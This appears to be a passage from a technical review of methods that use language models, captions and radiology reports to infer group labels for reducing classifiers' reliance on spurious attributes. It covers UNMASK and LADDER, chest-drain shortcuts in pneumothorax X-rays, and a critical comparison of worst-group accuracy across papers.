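Masking had the weakest effect on average, which supports the view that the classifier had learned a topic and not just a few words. But the comparison is observational. Reviews that mention music may also be longer or be about different films, and the classifier may be responding to those differences.

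### Having the language model write the rule

UNMASK, the method of Ravuru and Srivastava, addresses this problem by editing texts and observing whether the classifier changes its prediction. It also uses the language model differently. Instead of labelling every example, the model writes short programs that do so. For MultiNLI the method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their class labels. For each batch it proposes up to five surface patterns, each with a description and a line of Python code that returns true or false.
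2. Qwen3-32B checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites code that does not. After the removal of duplicates, 172 of the original 625 patterns remain.
3. A statistical test looks for patterns associated with a class in 70% of the examples and repeats the test on the other 30%. The ten highest-scoring patterns go forward.
4. A screening test keeps a pattern if the classifier predicts the associated class too often when the pattern is present but the class is wrong.
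5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct class. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the class without seeing the original label.
6. The classifier reads the original and edited versions. UNMASK confirms the pattern if its removal lowers the predicted probability of the associated class by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

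The test in step 3 uses the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a class $y$ when the pattern $b$ is present and when it is absent:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(y \mid b)\,/\,P(\text{not } y \mid b)}{P(y \mid \text{not } b)\,/\,P(\text{not } y \mid \text{not } b)}$$

In the sample, 53% of the pairs with a negation word were contradictions, compared with about 28% of the others, an odds ratio of 2.86. This correlation in the dataset does not show that a classifier uses negation, which is what the edits are meant to test.

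Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to BERT and RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned on MultiNLI. UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows some of these patterns, with the average change in BERT's predicted probability after the edit.

| Pattern | Class | Odds ratio | Change for BERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | yes | yes |
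| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | yes | yes |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | yes | yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | no | no |

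The last pattern had the highest odds ratio but failed the test for both networks. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The conclusion is reasonable, but this case is weak evidence for it. BERT's average change was almost as large as for ordinary negation, and only 27 examples had usable edits, so the test may have had too little data.

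### What the edits show

A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the correct class and 98 removed the pattern. But an edit can remove the pattern and keep its meaning. In one published example, the original sentence denies that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. The edited sentence uses "cannot" and "unknown", which still express negation but are not on UNMASK's list. The test therefore measures dependence on the listed words more than on negation in general.

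Also, when a text contains several patterns, GPT-4o's edit removes them together, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of each.

As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK on two sets of film reviews. It found patterns such as "superb" and "terrible" with average odds ratios of about 5, but removing them while preserving the sentiment hardly changed BERT's predictions. None of the 13 testable patterns passed. This shows that the test can reject strong correlations, although the control used one network and one training run.

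A pattern can pass the test without being spurious. In CivilComments, insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any pattern. Removing them, along with any other patterns in the comment, lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a good classifier should respond to them. Someone still has to decide which of the confirmed patterns a classifier should ignore.

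Six of the ten patterns found in CivilComments contain identity words, and together they cover all eight identities except male and female. Ravuru and Srivastava established this by comparing vocabularies. They did not measure how often UNMASK's rules agree with the crowd's labels on individual comments, so the rules' tagging accuracy is unknown.

### From confirmed patterns to groups

Each confirmed pattern divides the training set by class and by whether the pattern is present, which gives four groups in CivilComments without anyone having to label identities. UNMASK samples equally from these groups, pools the samples from all the patterns, and refits the classifier's last layer on them, as in DFR.

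| Groups used for last-layer retraining of BERT | Worst-group accuracy, CivilComments |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 59.0% |
| Ten words most associated with a class | 64.8% |
| Patterns from a language model, not validated | 65.1% |
| Associated words that pass UNMASK's statistical test | 68.2% |
| UNMASK's confirmed patterns | 71.8% |

RoBERTa reached 72.1%. Ravuru and Srivastava compare these results with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues published for DFR with hand-labelled groups. The scores are close, but the 70.1% comes from a different paper with a different training recipe, and BERT's result varied by about two points between runs. The comparison suggests the rules can replace identity labels for this purpose, but retraining the same network with each set of labels would be a firmer test.

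The ten words in the second row of the table are all insults, and none names an identity, yet they raised average worst-group accuracy by almost six points. The result varied by about seven points between runs. A gain in worst-group accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the inferred groups match the true ones. The ranking also depends on the training method. With a product of experts, which trains the network alongside a simple model that sees only the patterns, the insults gave 69.3% and UNMASK's patterns 66.0%.

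For MultiNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava used HANS, a test set for detecting classifiers that mistake shared words for entailment. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4%, little better than guessing, to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's rose by 4.1 points from 74.5%. Both gains came from a product of experts that also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and class. With last-layer retraining, BERT's worst-group accuracy on the usual negation groups fell from 62.1% to 37.9%.

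Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first three steps to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's answers. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In one part of the benchmark, answers of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4). In another, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" strongly predicted a preferred answer (odds ratio 22.7). They did not retrain any reward models or test whether any use these patterns. Some of the patterns may not be spurious. The strongest, with an odds ratio of 161, was refusing a request for personal information, which may be the right answer.

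UNMASK costs only about $10 in model fees for MultiNLI, and its rules give the same labels every time. But the rules can only find attributes that a line of code can express. They can't detect topic, tone or style, which require a model to read each text, as in Zhou and colleagues' method.

### Are classifiers trained on such labels stable?

Labels from a language model can make a classifier less consistent as well as less accurate. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained RoBERTa five times on human labels and five times on labels from each of two Qwen2.5 models (3 and 7 billion parameters). The table gives average accuracy, followed by the share of test predictions that stayed the same in all five runs.

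| Task | Human labels | 3B model's labels | 7B model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% / 90% | 93.3% / 90% | 93.0% / 87% |
| Product categories | 96.3% / 95% | 66.1% / 70% | 92.7% / 69% |
| Political manifestos | 83.6% / 82% | 66.0% / 50% | 71.5% / 30% |
| Offensive tweets | 91.1% / 89% | 86.9% / 47% | 83.9% / 77% |

The larger labelling model made the classifier more accurate on two tasks but did not reliably make it more stable. The errors were concentrated in rare classes, and accuracy stopped improving early as the training set grew. Lu and Smith explain the plateau by splitting the expected error into two parts:

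$$\text{error} \approx \text{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat P)\big]$$

Here KL measures how far apart two distributions are, $P$ is the true distribution of classes given the text, $P_S$ is the language model's version and $\hat P$ is the classifier's. More data shrinks the second part but not the first.

These were class labels, and the argument only partly carries over to group labels. A wrong group label changes only an example's weight, so the classifier does not learn to copy the tagger's mistakes. But if a tagger always overlooks a certain kind of mention, more data would not make the inferred groups any purer. The weakness on rare classes may also carry over, since Llama 2's tagging accuracy was lower in the worst group than on average.

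There is little evidence on how much worst-group accuracy varies between runs. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests on CivilComments, last-layer retraining raised the standard deviation from 1.3 to 1.9 points for BERT but lowered it from 0.7 to 0.3 for RoBERTa. Their rules are fixed, so these results don't show how noisy tags would affect the variation. Setlur and colleagues did use a language model's tags, but they don't report the variation between runs.

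Lu and Smith's more successful remedy would be easy to adapt. They prompted the 7B model several times with different worked examples and replaced the labels that changed with human ones. This recovered between 68% and 84% of the lost accuracy, except on film reviews, where little had been lost. Zhou and colleagues also looked for disagreement but discarded the affected labels. For group labels it would be better to have a person check them, because a minority group may have too few examples to discard any.

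## Can radiology reports supply the group labels?

Radiologists normally write a report on every X-ray, so hospitals already have expert descriptions of the images used to train a classifier. These reports can reveal which attribute the classifier relies on. They are less reliable for labeling each patient's group, because radiologists write them to answer a clinical question and often leave out what is irrelevant to it. LADDER, the main method that uses reports to raise worst-group accuracy, identifies the attribute from reports but infers each patient's label from the X-ray.

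### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain (or chest tube), which lets the air out. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a patient who already has a drain, which makes the drain a spurious attribute.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, measured the effect on NIH-CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing a network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set for drains. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure of 0.87 hid this gap because 80% of the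 cases had a drain. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. A class contains unlabelled subsets, and a model can fail on one of them while its overall score stays high. Spurious attributes are only one cause of these failures. A hip-fracture detector in the same study found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

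Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, argue that a spurious attribute misleads a network only if it is easier to learn than the features that define the class. Chest drains probably meet this condition, because a tube stands out on an X-ray while the edge of a collapsed lung can be faint.

Clustering a network's features can sometimes find such subsets without text. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the network's features for the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the cases in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. But the same approach barely separated bone X-rays with metal hardware from those without, and someone still had to look at each cluster to see what its cases had in common.

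### How LADDER works

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use report sentences to name what the clusters leave unnamed. Their method needs the classifier, a collection of sentences, and a model that relates images to text. For chest X-rays, that model is CXR-CLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on X-rays. The method has seven steps:

1. Translate the classifier's features into CXR-CLIP's vector space. If $\Phi(x)$ is the classifier's feature vector for image $x$ and $\Psi(x)$ is CXR-CLIP's vector for the same image, the translation is $\pi(x) = W^\top \Phi(x) + b$, with $W$ and $b$ chosen to minimise the average of $\lVert \pi(x) - \Psi(x) \rVert^2$ over the training images.
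2. Among the pneumothorax cases, subtract the average translated vector of the wrongly classified images from that of the correctly classified ones:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{correct}}} \pi(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{wrong}}} \pi(x)$$

3. Retrieve the 100 report sentences whose text vectors have the largest dot product with $\Delta$.
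4. Give these sentences to GPT-4o, which proposes hypotheses such as "the classifier is biased toward chest tubes" and writes five test sentences for each. GPT-4o sees no images, and the prompt never mentions tubes.
5. Score each image against each hypothesis $H$ by the dot product $s_H(x) = \pi(x)^\top \bar t_H$, where $\bar t_H$ is the average vector of the five test sentences. If the error rate among low-scoring images is well above that of the whole class, the hypothesis may explain the failures.
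6. Convert the scores into tags. LADDER passes $s_H(x)$ through a logistic function and tags the attribute as present if the result exceeds 0.5, which happens whenever $s_H(x)$ is positive. For each hypothesis, it then retrains the last layer on held-out images balanced by class and tag, as in DFR.
7. To classify a new image, use the last layer belonging to the hypothesis with the highest $s_H(x)$.

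The subtraction in step 2 reverses B2T's, so LADDER finds the cue the classifier relies on ("chest tube") rather than the group it fails on. One retrieved sentence described a mild increase in air and fluid "but with chest tube". The leading hypotheses were chest tubes, loculated pneumothorax (air trapped in a pocket), and pneumothorax size. Only the first is clearly spurious. The other two describe the disease itself, although retraining could still help if the classifier misses small cases.

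The sentences came from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of reports from a different hospital than the NIH images. LADDER used them as a vocabulary for chest X-rays but took the tags from the images, so a patient's tag would not change if a radiologist forgot to mention that patient's drain. The reports could still cause a description error if none of them mentioned the attribute that mattered.

The last two steps have weaknesses. A fixed cut-off of zero can divide the scores in the wrong place, as with CLIP's background tags. The rule in step 7 picks the hypothesis that fits the image best, so a patient without a drain may not get the last layer that was balanced for drains.

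### Results on X-rays and mammograms

On NIH-CXR14, the classifier was right for about 98% of pneumothorax patients with tubes and 31% of those without. Ghosh and colleagues also tested LADDER on two sets of mammograms. RSNA-Mammo has 11,913 patients, 486 of them with cancer, and VinDr-Mammo has 5,000 examinations from Vietnam. The spurious attribute in both was calcification (calcium deposits in the breast). The table gives what the paper calls worst-group accuracy, in percent.

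| Training method | NIH | RSNA | VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.3 | 69.8 | 45.6 |
| JTT | 70.4 | 68.5 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | 71.1 | 72.3 | 67.1 |
| DFR | 70.5 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| LADDER | 76.2 | 76.4 | 82.5 |

LADDER beat Group DRO and DFR by four to six points on NIH and RSNA and by more than 14 on VinDr, even though those two methods were given group labels from an outside source. It also did better on photographs. Its overall AUROC was slightly lower than under standard training, at 86.8 versus 87.4 on NIH.

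These scores are accuracies on one group chosen in advance, patients who have the disease but lack the spurious attribute, rather than minimums over all groups. A classifier that diagnosed pneumothorax in everyone would score 100%. AUROC would not reveal a milder bias toward positive diagnoses, because it does not depend on the classification threshold. Accuracy on patients with drains but no pneumothorax would help rule out this bias.

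The 60.3% for standard training on NIH also conflicts with the 31% above, since both describe pneumothorax patients without tubes. Ghosh and colleagues do not explain the difference. The 31% may come from LADDER's own tags and the 60.3% from a separate set of tube labels. The table also reports a spread of zero over three runs for every score, which gives no idea of how much the results vary.

The tube labels used as the standard of comparison on NIH are also inferred. Ghosh and colleagues followed Murali and colleagues, who searched MIMIC-CXR reports for terms indicating a tube, trained an image detector on the results, and ran it on the NIH images. LADDER's advantage over Group DRO and DFR therefore doesn't show that inferred labels can beat true ones. The advantage may come from errors in the tube labels, or from LADDER's use of several last layers that each correct for a different attribute.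 CXR-CLIP also learned from MIMIC-CXR, so its mistakes may resemble the detector's.

An earlier project produced the mammogram sentences, such as "there is calcification in the right breast", by filling templates with annotated attributes rather than taking them from radiologists' reports on patients. The VinDr result, LADDER's largest medical gain, is therefore little evidence of whether the method works on real reports. Calcifications can also be a sign of cancer, so they are a less clear-cut spurious attribute than drains.

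### Real and generated reports

Ghosh and colleagues also replaced the MIMIC-CXR sentences with reports that two models, RaDialog and cheXagent, generated for the NIH images the classifier had classified correctly. The real reports worked better, both for finding the failing groups and for raising worst-group accuracy, even though they described other patients.

The real and generated reports differed in more than who wrote them. With real reports, LADDER retrieved sentences that separated correct from wrong cases. With generated reports, GPT-4o was given only descriptions of correct cases, so it could not compare them with wrong ones. The models that generated the reports were also prompted for findings such as pneumonia and pneumothorax but not for tubes, which may have encouraged them to leave tubes out. The result favours real reports for now, but prompting for medical devices might narrow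 the gap.

### Reading drains from the image

Setlur and colleagues used GPT-4V, a 2023 model that accepts images, instead of the reports to look for drains in 2,400 NIH X-rays. Their prompt described where doctors insert a drain and which way it points. They had the model check for any tube, describe its location, and only then answer yes or no. They used the resulting dataset, CXR-Drain, to test PfR, training a linear layer on features from MedCLIP, another medical variant of CLIP.

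| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.8% | 76.1% |
| JTT | 56.5% | 77.5% |
| PfR | 68.6% | 76.7% |

PfR raised worst-group accuracy by almost 17 points without lowering the average. But Setlur and colleagues had no true drain labels, so they could neither check GPT-4V's tags nor run Group DRO on true groups for comparison. Because the same tags defined the groups for both training and testing, the worst-group score would not show whether GPT-4V consistently mistook another tube for a drain.

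In CXR-Drain, unlike in Waterbirds, the worst group was not the smallest. Setlur and colleagues point out that simple reweighting may do worse than Group DRO here, because reweighting favours rare groups whether or not the classifier fails on them.

People without medical training can label drains too. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes NEATX, a set of tube labels that two of the researchers made after studying guidelines. They examined 3,709 NIH images of pneumothorax cases and kept the 3,543 on which both were certain. A detector trained on these labels reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on images that a radiologist had labelled. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data science students independently labelled drains in another dataset, CheXpert, and discussed their disagreements.

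NEATX covers only patients with pneumothorax, which leaves two of the four groups unlabelled. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) labelled those groups using a detector trained on NEATX. The detector labelled 10,494 of the 22,931 test images without pneumothorax (46%) as showing drains. This seems high, and one likely reason is that the detector was trained only on pneumothorax patients, who often have drains. It also missed some drains. Pedersen and colleagues examined five images closely and found that three labelled "no drain" did show one, though five images are too few to estimate an error rate.

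In their tests, a classifier built on MedCLIP had an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found. MedCLIP may depend less on drains, but label errors would also shrink the gap by mixing the two groups. Cheplygina and colleagues warn against using non-expert labels to claim that one algorithm is better than another. Their warning applies at least as strongly to labels from a detector or GPT-4V.

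### Reading each patient's own report

A more direct approach is to extract the drain label from the report on the same X-ray. Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* at the Mayo Clinic, whose collection has 3.1 million chest X-ray studies. GPT-4o extracted ten types of tubes and lines from the reports, including chest tubes, and had to copy the sentence that mentioned each device. Its F1 score was 0.94 on 115 hand-labelled samples.

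This is the best available evidence that a language model can identify devices from reports, but the score combines different devices, and the score for chest tubes alone could be lower. Ilse and colleagues also improved the prompts in response to errors in this evaluation, so the score may be somewhat too high. They do not say whether the annotators looked at the X-rays or only at the reports. If the annotators used only the reports, the score measures how well GPT-4o reads them, and a drain that the radiologist did not mention would not count as an error.

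PadChest, a Spanish dataset, allows a comparison between reports and images. Its tube labels come from reports, some read by physicians and most by a neural network. Cheplygina and colleagues labelled 1,011 of its images by eye and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which the two sets of labels agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes and 0.72 for chest drains, and lower for the two other types. Some of the disagreement must be due to the non-expert labellers. The comparison probably understates omissions, because all 1,011 images had a tube in their report-based labels, which excluded patients whose reports mentioned no tube.

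None of this work used the labels to form groups and retrain a classifier. Ilse and colleagues used theirs to pretrain and test image encoders. No study, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have inferred groups from each patient's own report, checked them against the images, and measured worst-group accuracy after retraining. MIMIC-CXR would suit such a test because it pairs X-rays with their reports.

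### What radiologists leave out

The hardest error to fix is the omission of a finding from the report. Ilse and colleagues note that chest X-ray reports often omit medical devices or describe them only briefly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists tend to leave out findings that seem unimportant. Consistent with this, they found that the label "abnormal" in a set of bone X-rays covered 92% of fractures but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease.

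Omissions particularly harm the labels for the group without drains. Suppose 800 of 1,000 pneumothorax patients have a drain, the share that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, and radiologists leave a tenth of the drains out of their reports. If patients are labelled "no drain" whenever their report doesn't mention one, 80 patients with drains join the 200 without, and 29% of the inferred group is mislabelled. The inferred group with drains contains no errors, so checking only that group would not reveal the problem.

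One precaution is to label findings that a report doesn't mention separately from those it rules out. The prompt for chest CT reports in *GreenRFM* (2026) returns 1 if a finding is present, 0 if the report rules it out, and −1 if the report is ambiguous or lacks the information. The first of its 18 findings is medical material, which would include tubes. Ilse and colleagues' prompt returns an empty list when the report mentions no tubes, so an unmentioned tube can't be distinguished from no tube. The three-way answer is safer, but radiologists probably have little reason to write "no chest drain". Many patients would then have no group label, and someone would have to look at their X-rays.

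### Negation, earlier scans and hospital conventions

A report can also mention a disease or device that the patient doesn't have, as in "Chest tube removed, no pneumothorax." *CoRPA* (2025) notes that the automatic disease labels in MIMIC-CXR often contain false positives because the programs that made them mishandled negation and context.

Such mistakes affect the class as well as the attribute, because the disease labels in NIH-CXR14 and CheXpert also come from reports. Cheplygina and colleagues found that the NIH disease labels agreed at best moderately with three sets of labels from experts who had looked at the images. An X-ray with the wrong disease label ends up in the wrong group, and the classifier also trains on a wrong answer, so better drain labels alone would not solve the problem.

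Radiologists often compare an X-ray with an earlier one. Two of the sentences that LADDER retrieved did so, and another referred to a previous pneumothorax and to tubes placed during earlier treatment. That sentence didn't make clear whether the tubes were still there. This ambiguity does little harm when a sentence serves only to suggest "chest tube" as an attribute, but it can produce a wrong label for an individual patient. Ilse and colleagues told GPT-4o to extract only tubes mentioned in the current report, but to carry earlier disease findings forward unless the new report changed them. Carrying tube findings forward in the same way would recover some tubes that radiologists no longer mention, but would also keep some that doctors had since removed.

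Hospitals also differ in vocabulary, so a word list from one may miss drains at another. In their prompt, Ilse and colleagues list "pleural drain", "pigtail catheter" and "thoracostomy tube" among the names for a chest tube, and warn against confusing it with drains placed elsewhere in the chest. They also explain that "left" means the patient's left, which is on the right of the image.

Better extraction can reduce these errors. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) reports that a language model extracted findings from German reports on arm and hand X-rays with 98.1% to 99.0% accuracy. But the model caught only some of the findings that people had marked as uncertain. The study also did not compare the resulting classifiers with ones trained on human labels. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) is a small model that runs inside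 a hospital and marks each finding as present, absent or uncertain. It also copies the words that support its answer, so a person can check for a misread negation without rereading the whole report.

Other attributes, such as the settings of the X-ray machine, may not appear in reports. For these, LADDER can read the data stored with each image. On RSNA-Mammo, it found a 19.5-point gap in accuracy between cancer patients aged 70 or over and younger ones, and a 10-point gap between two ways of encoding brightness. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the records needed to define groups are often incomplete or missing in medical imaging.

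## How close do inferred groups come to true ones?

On standard benchmarks, classifiers trained on groups inferred from language come within about three points of the worst-group accuracy that true group labels give, and a few score slightly higher. Three papers report results with both inferred and true groups: those by Kim and colleagues (B2T), Setlur and colleagues (PfR), and Ghosh and colleagues (LADDER). The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. "True groups" means Group DRO with the dataset's own labels, and the differences use unrounded scores.

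| Method | Dataset | Standard training | JTT | Inferred groups | True groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2T | CelebA | 47.7 | 81.5 | 90.4 | 90.0 | +0.4 |
| B2T | Waterbirds | 62.6 | 83.8 | 90.7 | 89.9 | +0.8 |
| PfR | Waterbirds | 70.7 | 85.9 | 91.1 | 93.2 | −2.2 |
| PfR | CelebA | 54.8 | 82.5 | 88.1 | 90.8 | −2.7 |
| PfR | CivilComments | 61.4 | 72.7 | 77.8 | 80.2 | −2.4 |
| PfR | MultiNLI | 67.3 | 72.8 | 81.3 | 81.5 | −0.3 |
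| LADDER | Waterbirds | 69.1 | 84.5 | 91.4 | 87.1 | +4.3 |
| LADDER | CelebA | 62.2 | 87.2 | 88.9 | 88.1 | +0.8 |

PfR comes closest to a controlled test. Setlur and colleagues trained the same kind of linear layer on the same frozen features with the same algorithm, and changed only the group labels. The inferred labels did worse than the true ones on all four datasets. They don't report how much results varied between runs, but if the two sets of labels were equally good, the inferred ones would do worse on all four datasets by chance only one time in sixteen.

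The losses are small compared with what the labels achieve. The share of the possible gain that inferred labels deliver is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{inferred} - \text{standard}}{\text{true} - \text{standard}}$$

For PfR this is 87% on CivilComments, 90% on Waterbirds, 92% on CelebA and 98% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy was also about the same with either set of labels, except on CivilComments, where PfR's was higher (88.7% against 86.5%). PfR's shortfall on CivilComments may partly reflect a different balance between common and rare groups.

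### Did B2T really beat the true labels?

An inferred label is an attempt to reproduce the true one, so it is odd for the copy to do better. Kim and colleagues suggest that noise in the true labels may explain it. Chance is a simpler explanation. To see whether a difference stands out from the variation between runs, divide it by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar a - \bar b}{\sqrt{(s_a^2 + s_b^2)/n}}$$

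Here $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the two average scores, $s_a$ and $s_b$ their standard deviations, and $n$ the number of runs behind each. With three runs behind each average, $t$ has to exceed roughly 3 or 4 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the difference. Ghosh and colleagues used three runs. Kim and colleagues don't give a number, so the table uses an assumed value of three for them and treats all published spreads as standard deviations.

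| Comparison | Dataset | Difference in points | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2T and Group DRO | CelebA | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B2T and Group DRO | Waterbirds | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| LADDER and Group DRO | CelebA | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| LADDER and DFR | CelebA | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| LADDER and Group DRO | Waterbirds | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| LADDER and DFR | Waterbirds | 3.2 | 6.5 |

Both of B2T's wins are well within the noise. In another test in the same paper, Kim and colleagues added the meaningless keyword "face" to "man" on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy fell from 90.4% to 90.0%, a change the same size as B2T's lead over the true labels, and they describe this as no impact.

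The comparison between 90.0% and 89.9% also may not isolate the effect of the labels. Kim and colleagues took their baseline scores from the paper that introduced Correct-n-Contrast (CNC), another training method, and their wording suggests that these include the Group DRO scores. If so, the two results may differ in tuning and code as well as in labels. UNMASK's comparison with DFR has the same weakness.

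Finer groups can't explain the result. Kim and colleagues merged the keywords into land and water, and sorted the faces into "man" and everything else, so the inferred groups had the same number of attribute values as the true ones.

The noise explanation is possible but doesn't fit the pattern well. The Waterbirds background labels come from how the images were built, while the CelebA labels come from annotation known to contain mistakes. If noise in the true labels were limiting Group DRO, B2T should have gained more on CelebA than on Waterbirds, but it gained less. A direct test would be to have people relabel the images on which CLIP and the dataset disagree, then retrain on the corrected labels.

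In B2T's less prominent results, true labels did better than inferred ones. Kim and colleagues also tested on MetaShift, which associates cats with indoor scenes and dogs with outdoor ones, and on a ten-class version of it. They varied $p$, the weight of the minority groups, where a lower $p$ means a stronger spurious correlation. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Classes | $p$ | Standard training | Inferred groups | True groups |
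|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 50.0 | 74.5 | 77.8 |
| 2 | 6% | 47.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| 2 | 1% | 37.5 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| 10 | 12% | 68.6 | 70.1 | 68.8 |
| 10 | 6% | 67.0 | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| 10 | 1% | 63.2 | 65.2 | 66.3 |

Retraining with true group labels gave higher worst-group accuracy than retraining with inferred ones in five of the six settings, and the average advantage over all six was one point. With two classes and the strongest correlation, the inferred labels did nearly as well as the true ones, but this means little because true labels didn't help much there. With either kind of label, the classifier was right only about half the time on its worst group.

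### LADDER's larger lead

LADDER's lead on Waterbirds is too large to put down to chance, but that doesn't mean its labels were better than the true ones.

One difference is that LADDER refits the last layer on held-out validation images, while Group DRO normally trains only on the training set. The Waterbirds validation set has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set, so LADDER learned from many more examples of the hardest group. The extra examples can't explain LADDER's lead over DFR, which also refits on held-out validation images. However, DFR scored only 88.2% in these tests, compared with 92.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' own, and that 4.7-point shortfall is larger than LADDER's 3.2-point lead.

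Waterbirds is also a weak test of LADDER's tags, because LADDER could do well there even with poor ones. The validation set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so balancing it by class alone gives roughly equal groups.

LADDER's lead over DFR may come from the other attributes it corrects for. Ghosh and colleagues found that the original classifier was right on 97.3% of waterbirds that were flying and 68.6% of those that weren't. The true groups record only the background, so neither DFR nor Group DRO can balance for flight, whereas LADDER fits a separate last layer for each hypothesis. This would be an advantage of describing failures in language, but it wouldn't mean that LADDER labels backgrounds more accurately.

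LADDER's worst-group accuracy on CelebA depends on the captioner. It was 88.9% with captions from BLIP, 89.2% with BLIP-2, 90.3% with GPT-4o and 87.4% with ClipCap. Only the ClipCap result is below Group DRO's 88.1%.

Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison with a vision transformer, a different type of network. LADDER reached 84.5% on Waterbirds, DFR 76.2% and Group DRO 53.1%. Standard training reached 51.2%, so Group DRO improved on it by only about two points using true labels, compared with more than 20 in the other two papers. This Group DRO baseline was probably poorly tuned.

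### Why scores from different papers don't line up

Under standard training, worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 47.7% in Kim and colleagues' table, 54.8% in Setlur and colleagues' and 62.2% in Ghosh and colleagues'. These figures differ partly because the networks and training settings differ. Kim and colleagues trained a whole ResNet-50, Ghosh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with different settings, and Setlur and colleagues fitted a linear layer to CLIP's features.

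The accuracy of Group DRO with true labels also varies across papers, from 87.1% to 93.2% on Waterbirds. That range is wider than any gap between inferred and true labels in the first table, so comparisons across papers can lead to opposite conclusions. PfR's 91.1% with inferred groups is higher than the 89.9% for true groups in the B2T paper, but lower than the 93.2% that Setlur and colleagues measured with true groups on PfR's own features. Only the second comparison measures the effect of the labels, because it uses the same features.

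Setlur and colleagues describe CelebA with gender as the class and hair colour as the attribute, the reverse of the usual task. Training on that task would also rule out a comparison, but their scores suggest that the description is a mistake. Standard training had an average accuracy of 95.0%, close to the 94.9% in the B2T paper and the 94.1% in the LADDER paper, both of which classify hair colour. Its worst-group accuracy of 54.8% would be surprisingly low for a gender classifier built on CLIP's features, since CLIP recognises gender well.

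### Which labels chose the final model?

Like JTT, a method that trains on inferred groups still depends on true group labels if researchers use those labels on validation data to choose its settings and decide when to stop training.

Kim and colleagues list eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay and group adjustment to try. They report the test score from the pass over the data with the best worst-group accuracy in validation. Training on Waterbirds ran for 300 passes, so eight settings would give up to 2,400 versions of the network to choose from. They don't say whether the validation groups were true or inferred. True groups seem more likely, because Kim and colleagues followed Sagawa and colleagues' protocol and describe inferring labels only for the training images.

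Setlur and colleagues don't say how they chose settings or decided when to stop training, and their appendix covers proofs and prompts instead. They say that group annotations are unavailable unless they specify otherwise, which suggests that they made these choices without true group labels but doesn't confirm it.

Ghosh and colleagues make the strongest claim, that LADDER needs no true attribute labels for training or validation. They used a cut-off of 0.5 for its tags in every experiment, which leaves one fewer setting to tune. Refitting a layer still involves choices such as the learning rate and the number of steps, and they don't say how they made these choices when they describe the refit.

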